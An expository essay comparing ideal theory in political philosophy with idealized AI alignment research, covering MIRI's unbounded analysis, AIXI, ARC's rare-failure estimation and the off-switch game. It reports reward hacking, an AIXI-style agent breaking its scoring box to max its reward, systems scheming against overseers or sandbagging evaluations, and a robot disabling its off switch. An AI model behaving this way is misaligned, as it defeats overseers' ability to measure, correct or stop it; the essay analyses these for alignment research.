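# Whether idealized alignment theory can guide alignment practice under real constraints

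## Two senses of "ideal" in the theory of justice and in AI alignment

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. Some of it is pure theory, and much of that theory ignores real limits. Researchers have worked out what a machine could do with unlimited computing power, how it could learn from a person who never makes a mistake, and what a perfectly aligned system would be like, whether or not anyone knows how to build one. Engineers work with finite computers, fallible people and training methods they only partly understand. How far the theory can guide them is disputed.

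Political philosophers have a similar dispute about whether a theory of the perfectly just society helps anyone to improve an unjust one. They call theorizing about perfect justice *ideal theory*. *Non-ideal theory* is about what is better or worse, what to aim for and how to act while no society meets the ideal. Their arguments bear on alignment, but the word "ideal" has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can describe a false assumption that makes calculation easier, such as a physicist's frictionless plane, or a perfect outcome, such as a society that could not be more just. Deciding whether the false assumptions mislead people does not settle whether they need a description of the perfect outcome, or vice versa.

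### Rawls's order of work

The modern debate starts with the philosopher John Rawls and *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). His subject is the "basic structure" of society, the political constitution and main economic and social arrangements that settle people's rights, duties and prospects. Rawls first asks which principles would regulate a society where everyone acts justly and does their part in upholding just institutions. He calls this strict compliance theory. Partial compliance theory comes afterwards and deals with injustice: punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution, compensation, and the weighing of one institutional injustice against another.

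Rawls also assumes favourable circumstances, in which no severe poverty or similar hardship stops a society from carrying out the principles, and he treats the society as a closed system, isolated from other societies. But he holds fixed some general facts about human life, such as that material incentives motivate people, and rejects principles that could not remain stable given those facts.

Rawls grants that the problems of partial compliance are the urgent ones, but he begins with ideal theory because he believes it provides "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". At this point in the book he presents this more as a belief than as an argument, and he then says he will assume that no other route leads to a deeper understanding. Much of the later literature is, in effect, a request for the argument.

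Calls for less idealized theories of justice grew in the mid-2000s, after two articles. Charles Mills (2005) argued that ideal theory serves the privileged by drawing attention away from actual oppression. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2006) argued that people can tell which of two societies is more just without knowing what a perfectly just one looks like.

### Three disputes under one name

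As the literature on ideal and non-ideal theory grew, writers began to misunderstand one another because they used the two terms differently. *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini 2012) identifies three contrasts that the terms were used to draw.

The contrast closest to Rawls's text is between full and partial compliance. It raises the question of what a person owes when others do not do their part. Valentini imagines a wealthy woman who gives away her fair share, the amount that would end poverty in her society if everyone else gave theirs, but nobody else does. If she could help many more people at little cost to herself, she arguably ought to give more. A man who campaigns for reform five hours a week may owe no more than that, because what reform lacks is more campaigners. And a man who would be alone in protesting against an unjust imprisonment may not have to protest at all, since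 he would achieve nothing and earn only hostility. Valentini doubts that any master principle covers all three cases, and suggests that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power. A theory of full compliance identifies the shortfall in each case but does not settle how the person should respond to it.

Utopian and realistic theories of justice differ over feasibility constraints, the facts about what agents can or will do that limit what a theory may recommend. G. A. Cohen held that principles of justice depend on no facts at all, and thought Rawls accommodated them too much. Political realists think Rawls accommodated them too little, and want theorists to reckon with selfishness, conflict and existing power. Valentini illustrates the problem with each approach by supposing that justice requires the rich to give 60% of their income to the poor. A theorist who prescribes 60%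 will probably change nobody's conduct. A theorist who takes selfishness as given and prescribes 1% may persuade the rich to give that much, but hides how badly they are behaving.

The last contrast is between end-state and transitional theory. In his later work, Rawls says that the ideal supplies the long-term goal and that non-ideal theory is about how to work toward it, usually in gradual steps. Sen calls the search for the perfectly just arrangement "transcendental" and denies that we must complete it before we can make improvements.

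Valentini concludes that no level of realism is right in general. A theory meant to measure a society's failings should assume that people act justly, while one meant to give advice that people will follow should allow for unjust conduct. This resolves much of the dispute between Rawlsians and realists, because they are answering different questions. It does less to resolve the dispute over end states, because Sen and Rawls's defenders give different answers to the same question of whether reformers need the ideal to know what counts as progress.

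### Reasons for an assumption, jobs for an ideal

More recent work in political philosophy sorts assumptions by which of four reasons the theorist has for making them. Each reason has a counterpart in alignment.

| Reason for the assumption | In Rawls | A counterpart in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfection: it is part of what makes the outcome perfect | Everyone complies with just institutions | The system never deceives the people who oversee it |
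| Scope: it marks where the theory applies | The society does not suffer severe hardship | The developers have time to test the system before release |
| Feasibility: it concedes something to what agents can do | People respond to material incentives | The system runs on hardware that could exist |
| Simplification: it makes the theorist's work easier | The society has no neighbours | The person who demonstrates a task makes no errors |

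What a critic of an assumption has to show depends on why the assumption was made. If it was made to simplify, the critic has to show that the conclusion changes without it, since everyone already knew it was false. If it was made to describe perfection, it is false of the present world by design, and the critic has to argue that it misdescribes perfection or that such a description is of no use. Philosophers do not always agree on which reason applies. Some read full compliance as a feature of the perfectly just society. Others think it is part of evaluating any principle, since to judge a principle is to judge what happens when people follow it.

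An ideal might be used in any of three ways. As a *benchmark*, it helps us judge which of two imperfect options is better. As a *target*, it is a long-term goal that present steps should bring nearer. As a *gauge*, it helps settle which conduct is permissible or fitting in the meantime, such as whether citizens may break the law to resist an unjust policy. Rawls uses his ideal in all three ways, but they require different assumptions. Full compliance makes sense in a benchmark, because a society with some wrongdoing is less just than one with none, but a reformer who adopts it as a target is pursuing something no society will achieve.

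The two sides also tend to argue about claims of different strength, so both could be right. Critics mostly attack the claim that non-ideal theory needs the ideal, whereas defenders often claim only that the ideal is some help.

### How a trained system gets its objective

Programmers *train* a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers little by little until its outputs do well on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a numerical *reward*, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible over the long run (Gabriel, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*).

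Nobody can write down a number for everything people care about, so designers use a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for what they actually want. In Gabriel's example, the designers wanted an artificial player to finish a race in the computer game CoastRunners, but they rewarded it for its score. The player went in circles collecting points and never finished. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gabriel adds that even when a proxy is almost right, the outcome that scores best on it can be disastrous by the true objective.

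A chatbot has no built-in score, so developers commonly create one through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*. People judge which of two answers to the same request is better, and the developers train a second model to predict those judgments. The second model's predictions of human approval serve as the proxy, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this model rates highly.

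An example in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) shows what such a proxy contains. Two raters rank three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that it has a complicated agenda that fits neither description (3). Rater A prefers them in the order 3, 1, 2 and rater B in the order 2, 3, 1. When the rankings are split into pairwise comparisons, output 3 wins three of its four, output 2 wins two and output 1 wins one. Training therefore favours output 3, which is A's first choice and B's second, without any check on whether it is true.

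### False premises and perfect outcomes

An *idealizing assumption* is a premise that is false of real systems but that a theorist adopts to make a problem tractable. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, relies on one. Instead of having designers specify a reward, the system infers which reward the behaviour it observes would maximize. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the task in 2000, in words that Gabriel quotes, as "extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour". The idealizing assumption is that the observed behaviour is optimal. If a chess player blunders away her queen, an algorithm that treats her play as optimal has to infer that she wanted to lose it.

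Although the method has a false premise, that definition does not describe an ideal, in the sense of a perfectly aligned machine. Gabriel makes this point by listing the questions it leaves open: whose behaviour the system should learn from, who decides, and whether to leave out people who are manifestly unethical.

An *alignment ideal* describes a fully aligned AI system or a fully satisfactory outcome. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its AI model Claude, comes close to one. It describes the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have: honest, caring, helpful, and disposed not to undermine human oversight. This ideal does not rely on false simplifying assumptions. The document states that training remains imperfect, that parts of Claude's character will likely not fit the vision, and that competition, lack of time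 and immature science constrain the company. It also says that Anthropic is not creating Claude "the way an idealized actor would in an idealized world".

This ideal is unusual in allowing for flaws in the model it describes. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give human oversight priority over its broader ethical judgment during the present period, because training may have left it with harmful values or mistaken views that people need to be able to find and correct. They would have much less reason to ask this of a model that everyone knew to be flawless. Some philosophers of justice similarly imagine an ideal society as one equipped to contain wrongdoing when it occurs, rather than one in which nobody ever does wrong.

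Other theories combine the two senses differently. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power, is heavily idealized but includes no account of what people should want from such an agent. Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, is an alignment ideal defined by what idealized people would want, so there would be no proposal without the idealization.

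Non-ideal theorists also use false premises. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) states that non-ideal theorizing "can and will idealize in various ways". So a critic who shows that real people are poor demonstrators has found a fault in inverse reinforcement learning, but has not addressed whether engineers need a picture of the perfectly aligned system.

### What carries over from justice to alignment

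Writers on AI ethics have already drawn on this debate, mostly on the non-ideal side. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), applied the criticism of ideal theory to work on fair algorithms, and *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) extends it to work on transparency, accountability and explainability. Some of the debate's arguments carry over better than others. Scientists in every field have to judge whether a simplification misleads, and political philosophers have no special authority on that question. But they have closely studied how a perfect version of a standard bears on imperfect cases, and that work is relevant here because alignment, like justice, is a standard that things can fall short of.

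Disagreement about the standard itself also arises in AI alignment, where it is worse. Rawls distinguishes the shared concept of justice from rival conceptions of it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals in the alignment literature that differ even about what people are trying to align. *Task Reliability* concerns measurable behaviour and requires a system to do what its developers intend. *Social Judiciousness* concerns systems in their social setting and counts a system as misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends. *Takeover Avoidance* concerns what very capable future systems will optimize for. These ideals can conflict. A language model that makes up fewer facts is more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that the change also makes the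 model more competent without adding a safeguard. Calling one system "more aligned" than another is therefore not very informative unless one specifies the ideal.

The problem of partial compliance applies to AI alignment almost unchanged when the agents are people. Askell and colleagues think a wiser and better coordinated civilization would be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They defend Anthropic's participation as a bet that it is better to help shape the technology than to abstain. This is an answer to Valentini's question of what to do when others do not do their part, but we cannot tell from a description of the wiser civilization whether it is the right answer.

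The facts that limit the ideal are less fixed in AI alignment than in the theory of justice. Rawls could take human motivation as more or less given, whereas engineers can change an AI system's dispositions by changing its training, though only within limits. Gabriel argues that the way a system is built may influence which values it can hold, because reinforcement learning fits naturally with moral theories that tell agents to maximize something, and less easily with rights that no gain may override. But this limit comes from current techniques, and new ones may change it.

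The largest difference is that developers can retrain a system with one thing changed, put it through the same situation a thousand times and count the failures, which nobody can do with a society. This gives alignment researchers a better chance of treating ideals as hypotheses about how to solve a problem, and giving them up if they fail. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson recommends this approach, and Fazelpour and Lipton take up her view. She attributes the approach to non-ideal theorists and contrasts them with ideal theorists, who use their ideals as standards that practice cannot refute.

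The advantage has limits. Jha and colleagues note the worry that a system with more awareness of its own situation could scheme against its overseers or deliberately underperform in an evaluation. No laboratory test covers the social effects of a system that millions of people use. Some failures might leave no chance to try again, which is why Askell and colleagues put such weight on avoiding irrecoverable mistakes. Testing can also conflict with honesty. Askell and colleagues want to be honest with Claude, but they also want to observe it in artificial scenarios that would be too dangerous to stage for real, and they say they are still thinking about the right balance.

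### Whether to keep the labels

Given this ambiguity, McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of "Ideal Theory" and "Non-Ideal Theory"*, recommend no longer using the term "ideal theory". They observe that Rawls introduced it as a technical term and that his successors have not kept to his meaning. Even Valentini's three contrasts miss some prominent uses. Anderson's distinction between standards and hypotheses fits none of them, and specialists disagree about whether Cohen's view belongs to the debate.

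McPherson and Plunkett also see no single useful meaning for the term. Idealizations differ in their object, their purpose, the harm they can do, and how far they go. A theorist may suppose, for example, that citizens know the basics of their constitution, or that they know everything. A technical term is worth having only if it is precise, and this one invites bad inferences. A reader who has seen a good reason to assume full compliance in one project may think it also justifies a different idealization in another, because both have the same name. McPherson and Plunkett regard the blanket dismissal of ideal theory as a mistake of this kind.

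They also consider reserving "ideal theory" for theories of the perfect version of something, but doubt that this repair works. Two theorists who build different idealizations into "perfect justice" may each be right relative to their own, which would leave them nothing to disagree about. The three alignment ideals give some support to this doubt, since a dispute over which of them is *really* alignment could well be merely verbal. But the ideals also have conflicting implications for whether to spend a research budget on reducing made-up facts, and that conflict is substantive.

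The proposal is narrower than it sounds, because McPherson and Plunkett do not object to idealizing or to inquiry into perfect justice, and they think many of the debates now conducted under these labels are important. They ask authors to name the particular idealization, say how far it goes and give the reason for it. Both questions about alignment theory pass that test, because neither needs the word "ideal". The first is whether assuming that a human demonstrator never errs misleads designers. The second is whether designers need an account of the perfectly aligned system before they can tell a better system from a worse one.

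## Solving the problem first without limits on computing power

Of the false assumptions alignment theorists make, they have defended unlimited computing power at greatest length. An *unbounded solution* is a procedure that would solve a problem given more computing power than could physically exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the search for such solutions *unbounded analysis*. For much of the 2010s, MIRI chose its problems mainly this way. Its researchers wanted to find the parts of alignment that nobody understood even in principle, and did not intend to run the resulting programs.

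In 2015 MIRI illustrated the method with a computer the size of Jupiter that has robotic factories and one goal, to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal is far simpler than anything people want, and hardware is no obstacle, yet nobody could write the program. The computer could build a model of the world by brute force, trying every program up to some length, discarding those that contradict its observations so far, and giving more weight to the shorter ones that remain. But the remaining programs are opaque. They predict what the computer will observe next, and nothing in them is labeled "carbon". If the best model describes atoms at first and quantum fields later, the programmer needs a way to identify diamond in both.

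### The relaxation argument

The case for starting with such problems has four steps:

1. Any method that aligns an AI system on real computers would also work for a designer with unlimited computing power.
2. So if nobody knows a method for the unlimited case, nobody knows one for real computers.
3. Nobody knows a method for the unlimited case.
4. So research should begin with the unlimited case.

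Computer scientists call removing a constraint *relaxing* a problem. The alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) that a relaxed problem can never be harder than the original, because every solution to the original still works. Someone with a Jupiter-sized computer can run the same solution and leave nearly all of the machine idle. The inference from step 1 to step 2 is therefore sound, as long as "knows" is taken literally, since a company could build an aligned system by luck and be unable to tell that it had.

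Step 4 does not follow from the other steps. They imply only that whoever finds a practical method will also have an unbounded one at that moment. That person need not have found the unbounded method earlier, and looking for it may not have been the quickest route to the practical one. Step 4 is a claim about priorities, so it needs separate support.

Defenders of solving the problem first without limits on computing power have offered several reasons. johnswentworth compares research to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver of a petrol car can ignore filling stations because they are everywhere, but the driver of an electric car has to plan the route around charging points. Computing power and data get cheaper every year, so johnswentworth argues that researchers can treat problems that more of either would solve like finding petrol, and should plan around the problems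 that would remain. Donald Hobson, replying to johnswentworth's post, adds that the unlimited version of an algorithm is often easier to find than an efficient one and is a good starting point for approximations. MIRI's reason has more to do with safety. It argues that people who cannot say how they would solve a problem by brute force are probably missing a concept, and that if they go ahead anyway, they may build a powerful system they do not understand.

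All of these are claims about how research tends to go, so they depend on evidence from actual research. MIRI's favourite example is chess.

### Chess from Shannon to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess, had a man inside. One of his reasons was that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last. He was right about the Turk but wrong that a machine could not play chess. He lacked the idea of a search tree, in which a machine works through every possible move and reply.

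Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes how a machine could play perfectly. The machine lists all its moves, all the replies, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game must end eventually because fifty moves without a capture or pawn move make a draw. The machine then works backwards, counting a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are some 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

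Most of the paper describes a practical alternative. The machine looks a few moves ahead and scores the position, counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. It picks the move with the highest score, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that lowers it most. The practical program keeps the structure of the perfect one but estimates the value of a position instead of searching to the end of the game.

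IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. Faster hardware helped, but programmers also needed new ideas. One was alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a line of play once it finds an opponent's reply that makes the line worse than a move already examined. A machine with unlimited computing power would not need pruning, because it could examine every line.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), draws the lesson that nobody could have justified much confidence in a chess program before understanding search trees. That seems right, but an example in Shannon's paper counts against a general rule of starting with the ideal. In 1914, decades before anyone published the general solution, Torres y Quevedo built a device that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a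 king, using explicit rules for that one ending.

The theory of perfect play also leaves out how difficult a win is, which imperfect players need to know. To a perfect player, every position is won, drawn or lost, and the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Shannon jokes that a game between two such players would end before the first move, with either an agreed draw or a resignation. He took his point values from the experience of good players because the theory of perfect play doesn't contain any.

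Chess also suits the method unusually well because its goal is so clear, which is one of Shannon's reasons for choosing it. The rules define checkmate, so unlimited search only has to find a way to reach it. Yudkowsky imagines a theorist who defines the perfect chess program as the one that always picks the move with the most "ideal goodness", but never says how to calculate ideal goodness. No computer of any size could run that program, so it is not an unbounded solution. Much of alignment still lacks a solution that could run even with unlimited computing power.

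### AIXI

Reinforcement learning does have a counterpart to Shannon's exhaustive search in AIXI, which Marcus Hutter published in 2000. An agent and its environment take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation together with a reward. AIXI treats every program that could generate observations and rewards in response to actions as a hypothesis about the environment. It is the policy π, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest value of

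V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π)

The sum runs over all programs q. R(q, π) is the total reward that the policy would collect if q were the true environment, usually with later rewards discounted. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. These weights form the *universal distribution*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s and formalizes the preference for simple explanations. Each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to other measures of success, calls AIXI a "nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence".

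AIXI's definition assumes more than a powerful computer. No computer could calculate AIXI's choices exactly, however long it ran, so programmers can only approximate them. The definition also places the agent outside its environment, and the two exchange only actions, observations and rewards. AIXI can therefore never damage or alter its own machinery, whereas a robot could drop an anvil on its own processor. Finally, AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that a computer could at least approximate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI, which is uncomputable, therefore cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI.

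Researchers have used AIXI to define intelligence and to show how an intelligent agent could be misaligned. Shane Legg and Hutter's "universal measure of intelligence" builds on AIXI and scores agents by how much reward they collect across all computable environments. Soares and Fallenstein object that the highest-scoring agents would probably be ones that seize control of their own observations. MIRI's 2015 post gives the example of a box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. If the box is indestructible, AIXI-style brute force will learn to answer very well, but if it is an ordinary box, the highest-scoring plan is probably to break it open and set the score to the maximum.

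Yudkowsky considers AIXI a watershed because it gave people an example of a misaligned agent with a complete mathematical definition. Critics could then use that definition to prove things about the agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) turn familiar objections to placing the agent outside the world into theorems, mostly about a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Such proofs are a benefit of the unbounded approach, though engineers could learn the basic lesson without it. The designers of the CoastRunners player learned from an ordinary program that an agent can score highly without finishing the race.

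### Tiling agents and two pitfalls

Some problems, such as the *tiling agents* problem, remain unsolved even in a very simplified world. An AI system that improves itself is in effect designing its successor, and its makers would want each successor to keep the same goals. The tiling agents problem is to describe the simplest interesting agent that would approve a successor like itself, which could then do the same, as identical tiles can cover a floor.

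With unlimited computing power, an agent could simply simulate its successor exactly and check everything the successor would do. But an agent has to be larger than whatever it simulates exactly, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. Yudkowsky uses this example to illustrate a pitfall of unbounded analysis, which is that it can simplify away the hard part of a problem, in this case how an agent could trust something at least as capable as itself. He responds by adding a requirement that the agent approve its successor on general grounds, without knowing its exact actions.

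MIRI's next model met this requirement by giving the agent a world with known rules and unlimited time to search for proofs. The agent may build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will serve its goals. The obvious proof is that the successor acts only on what it has proved, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good. The agent cannot prove the second step for a successor that reasons in the same system, because Löb's theorem (1955) implies that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The agent can therefore approve only successors that reason in a weaker system, so each generation is weaker than the last.

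More computing power would not remove that obstacle, so the method has isolated a real difficulty in the model. The difficulty may still come from the logical setting, and agents that reason with probabilities might never face it. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible, but asks anyone who believes it to show how the probabilities would help.

The other pitfall Yudkowsky admits is hiding the hard part of a problem in a residual term. For example, AIXI's definition breaks down if the agent's actions can affect its own hardware. A theorist could repair the formula by adding a term for the value of all such effects. The formula would then look complete, but nobody could program it, because the theorist has not said how to calculate the new term. Yudkowsky considers it a warning sign of both pitfalls if a paper was too easy to write. He also concedes that mistakes are harder to catch in this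 kind of work, because nobody can run the code.

### Who gets the extra computing power

Step 1 of the relaxation argument is true if the extra computing power goes only to the designer. Jacob Cannell, commenting on MIRI's post, suggested that a lot of computing power might make alignment harder. Nate Soares, who wrote the post, replied that "you can always just… not use it".

That answer is good as long as the power is optional, but often the power belongs to the system that needs aligning. Asking whether a reward would still be safe for an agent that searches through every possible plan adds a requirement to the problem instead of relaxing it. For example, a scoring box that is secure against a weak program would be useless against AIXI. In such cases, a solution that works under real limits may fail without them, so step 1 is false.

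Public-key encryption, for example, protects a message because an eavesdropper cannot do the necessary calculation in time. The message stays safe if only the sender has unlimited computing power, but the scheme fails if the eavesdropper has it too. That failure is a poor reason to conclude that nobody knows how to send a secret message.

There may still be good reason to demand methods that work for a system of any strength, because a developer who expects AI systems to become far more capable will not want a safeguard that works only on weak ones. But that reason depends on a forecast about AI, and the logic of relaxation does not strengthen it.

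### A hard problem or one bad algorithm

Even if only the designer benefits, a failure that occurs with unlimited computing power may be specific to one algorithm. johnswentworth had recommended asking what would go wrong if an AI system modelled the world by something like Solomonoff's method, arguing that any failures left over must be the hard ones. In the comments, John Maxwell pointed out that some failures appear only when computing power is unlimited. One is the "malign universal prior". Some of the short programs that Solomonoff's method considers might simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could predict our observations accurately for a time in order to mislead us later. Maxwell asked whether every algorithm would have this problem when scaled up, or only Solomonoff's.

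johnswentworth agreed that a failure of one unlimited algorithm does not make the problem hard. Designers in the relaxed problem are allowed to use Solomonoff's method but do not have to, and if they can avoid the trouble by not using it, the problem is easy. Only when nobody knows any way round a problem, with unlimited data and computing power, is it a good candidate for a hard one. This makes the test much more demanding than the original post suggested. It is not enough to study AIXI and list its faults.

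The diamond problem may have the same weakness. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on MIRI's post, suspected that it arises from picturing intelligence as something like AIXI, which has enough computing power to use a single true model of the world at the lowest level. An agent with limited resources has to keep several models and use the detailed ones only where the added precision justifies the extra computation. Its designers would need to link the idea of a carbon atom across those models, and Sotala expected ordinary AI research to work out how, since no AI system would get far without it. He granted Soares's point that extra computing power does not literally make a problem harder, but he worried that assuming such power leads researchers to look in the wrong place.

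### Dewey's assessment and MIRI's change of course

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI, published his view of this research, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". The research aimed to give a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and decide, leaving efficiency aside. Dewey agreed that AIXI was unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. He thought that if the approach was going to help with advanced systems, some of its results should already apply to current ones.

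He also gave weight to how few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the work, which he did not think its unusual style could fully explain. He thought training systems to reason from human examples and feedback was a better alternative. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's programme would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if there were little other alignment research, and at about 10% once he took the other research into account. He still wanted funders to support some of it, partly because few others would. Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents.

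Dewey's figures are one person's judgment, and he expected parts of his assessment to prove mistaken. Still, he identified the weak point of the argument. He did not deny that a practical solution would also work with unlimited computing power, but he doubted that answers from the unlimited case would carry over to practice. Much of his remaining hope for the programme rested on the possibility that advanced AI would be unlike the machine learning of 2017. That has not happened so far, since the leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent.

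MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its stated reasons were mostly about time rather than the merits of unbounded analysis. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research could progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive, and the public and politicians more receptive to warnings, than they expected. MIRI now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. When it said in 2020 that its research push had "largely failed", it was referring to a more engineering-heavy programme that began in 2017.

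The announcement shows how long the method can take. In chess, 47 years passed between an unbounded solution and a champion program. In a late 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence, and they did not yet have unbounded solutions to several of the problems on their agenda.

### The Alignment Research Center's estimation work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, also puts theory first. ARC accepts that it "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", but says this approach lets it consider many ideas quickly. Unlike MIRI's agenda, ARC's recent work accounts for the amount of computation needed at every step.

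The problem is to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. The usual method is sampling, in which testers run the system on many random inputs and count the failures. Sampling becomes impractical when failures are rare enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

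ARC conjectures from this that, for any type of network, there should be a procedure that takes the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure, and estimates the average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*. The procedure must reason from the structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In the simplest version, the explanation only has to exist, as if someone with unlimited computing power had chosen the most helpful one. ARC concedes that this version is not very useful on its face, since nobody may be able to find the explanation. Another version therefore requires that finding the explanation take at most about as long as training the network. This also settles who gets the extra computing power, since training the network and finding the explanation get the same amount.

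By 2026 ARC had a proof and a working algorithm for a simple case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic layered networks with random weights, as they are before training. The algorithm keeps a statistical summary of the signals at each layer (their averages, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve) and computes the next layer's summary from the weights, without running inputs through the network. For a network n neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The new method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the number of layers is fixed and the required accuracy is high enough.

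In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare events. On a budget comparable to 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities that small.

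Theory helped in practice here, because the error analysis by Wu and colleagues led them to make two corrections to the basic algorithm. When they removed the corrections, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. But the important idealization in this case is that the weights are random. When they used the method to train a small network, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees do not cover networks that are already partly trained.

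ARC has invited outsiders to improve on the algorithm. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* sets the task for random networks with 16 layers, more than any that Wu and colleagues tested. Entries close in October 2026. Trained networks are a bigger step, because training puts structure into the weights that the estimator would have to account for. In its 2026 account of the programme, ARC reports that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

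## A machine that defers to people: assistance games

Alignment theorists often assume unlimited computing power and a person who never chooses wrongly. Both assumptions appear in the *assistance game*, a model of a machine that works for someone without knowing exactly what that person wants. In a simple version, one of the machine's best options is always to let the person switch it off. Researchers have since removed the assumptions behind that result one at a time, and one group has trained a working assistant on a large version of the game.

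### Players, reward and knowledge

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game to fix two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that infers a reward from someone's morning routine and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches is a poor teacher, because an efficient demonstration never shows what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

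The game has two players, a human and a robot, who each choose an action at every step. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the two actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities by watching what the human does. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. In a solution, the robot learns and the human teaches whenever doing so raises their shared reward, so the designer doesn't have to specify either behavior.

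In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that takes this as an expert's demonstration learns only that θ is above one half, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the same robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. They conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour when they know a robot is learning from them.

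### The off-switch result

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the framework to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human, for whom the action is worth some amount U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

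Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's distribution, so the best the robot can do without asking is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a fully rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The outcome is then worth max(U, 0), and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than E[U] or 0. Therefore

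E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

and waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

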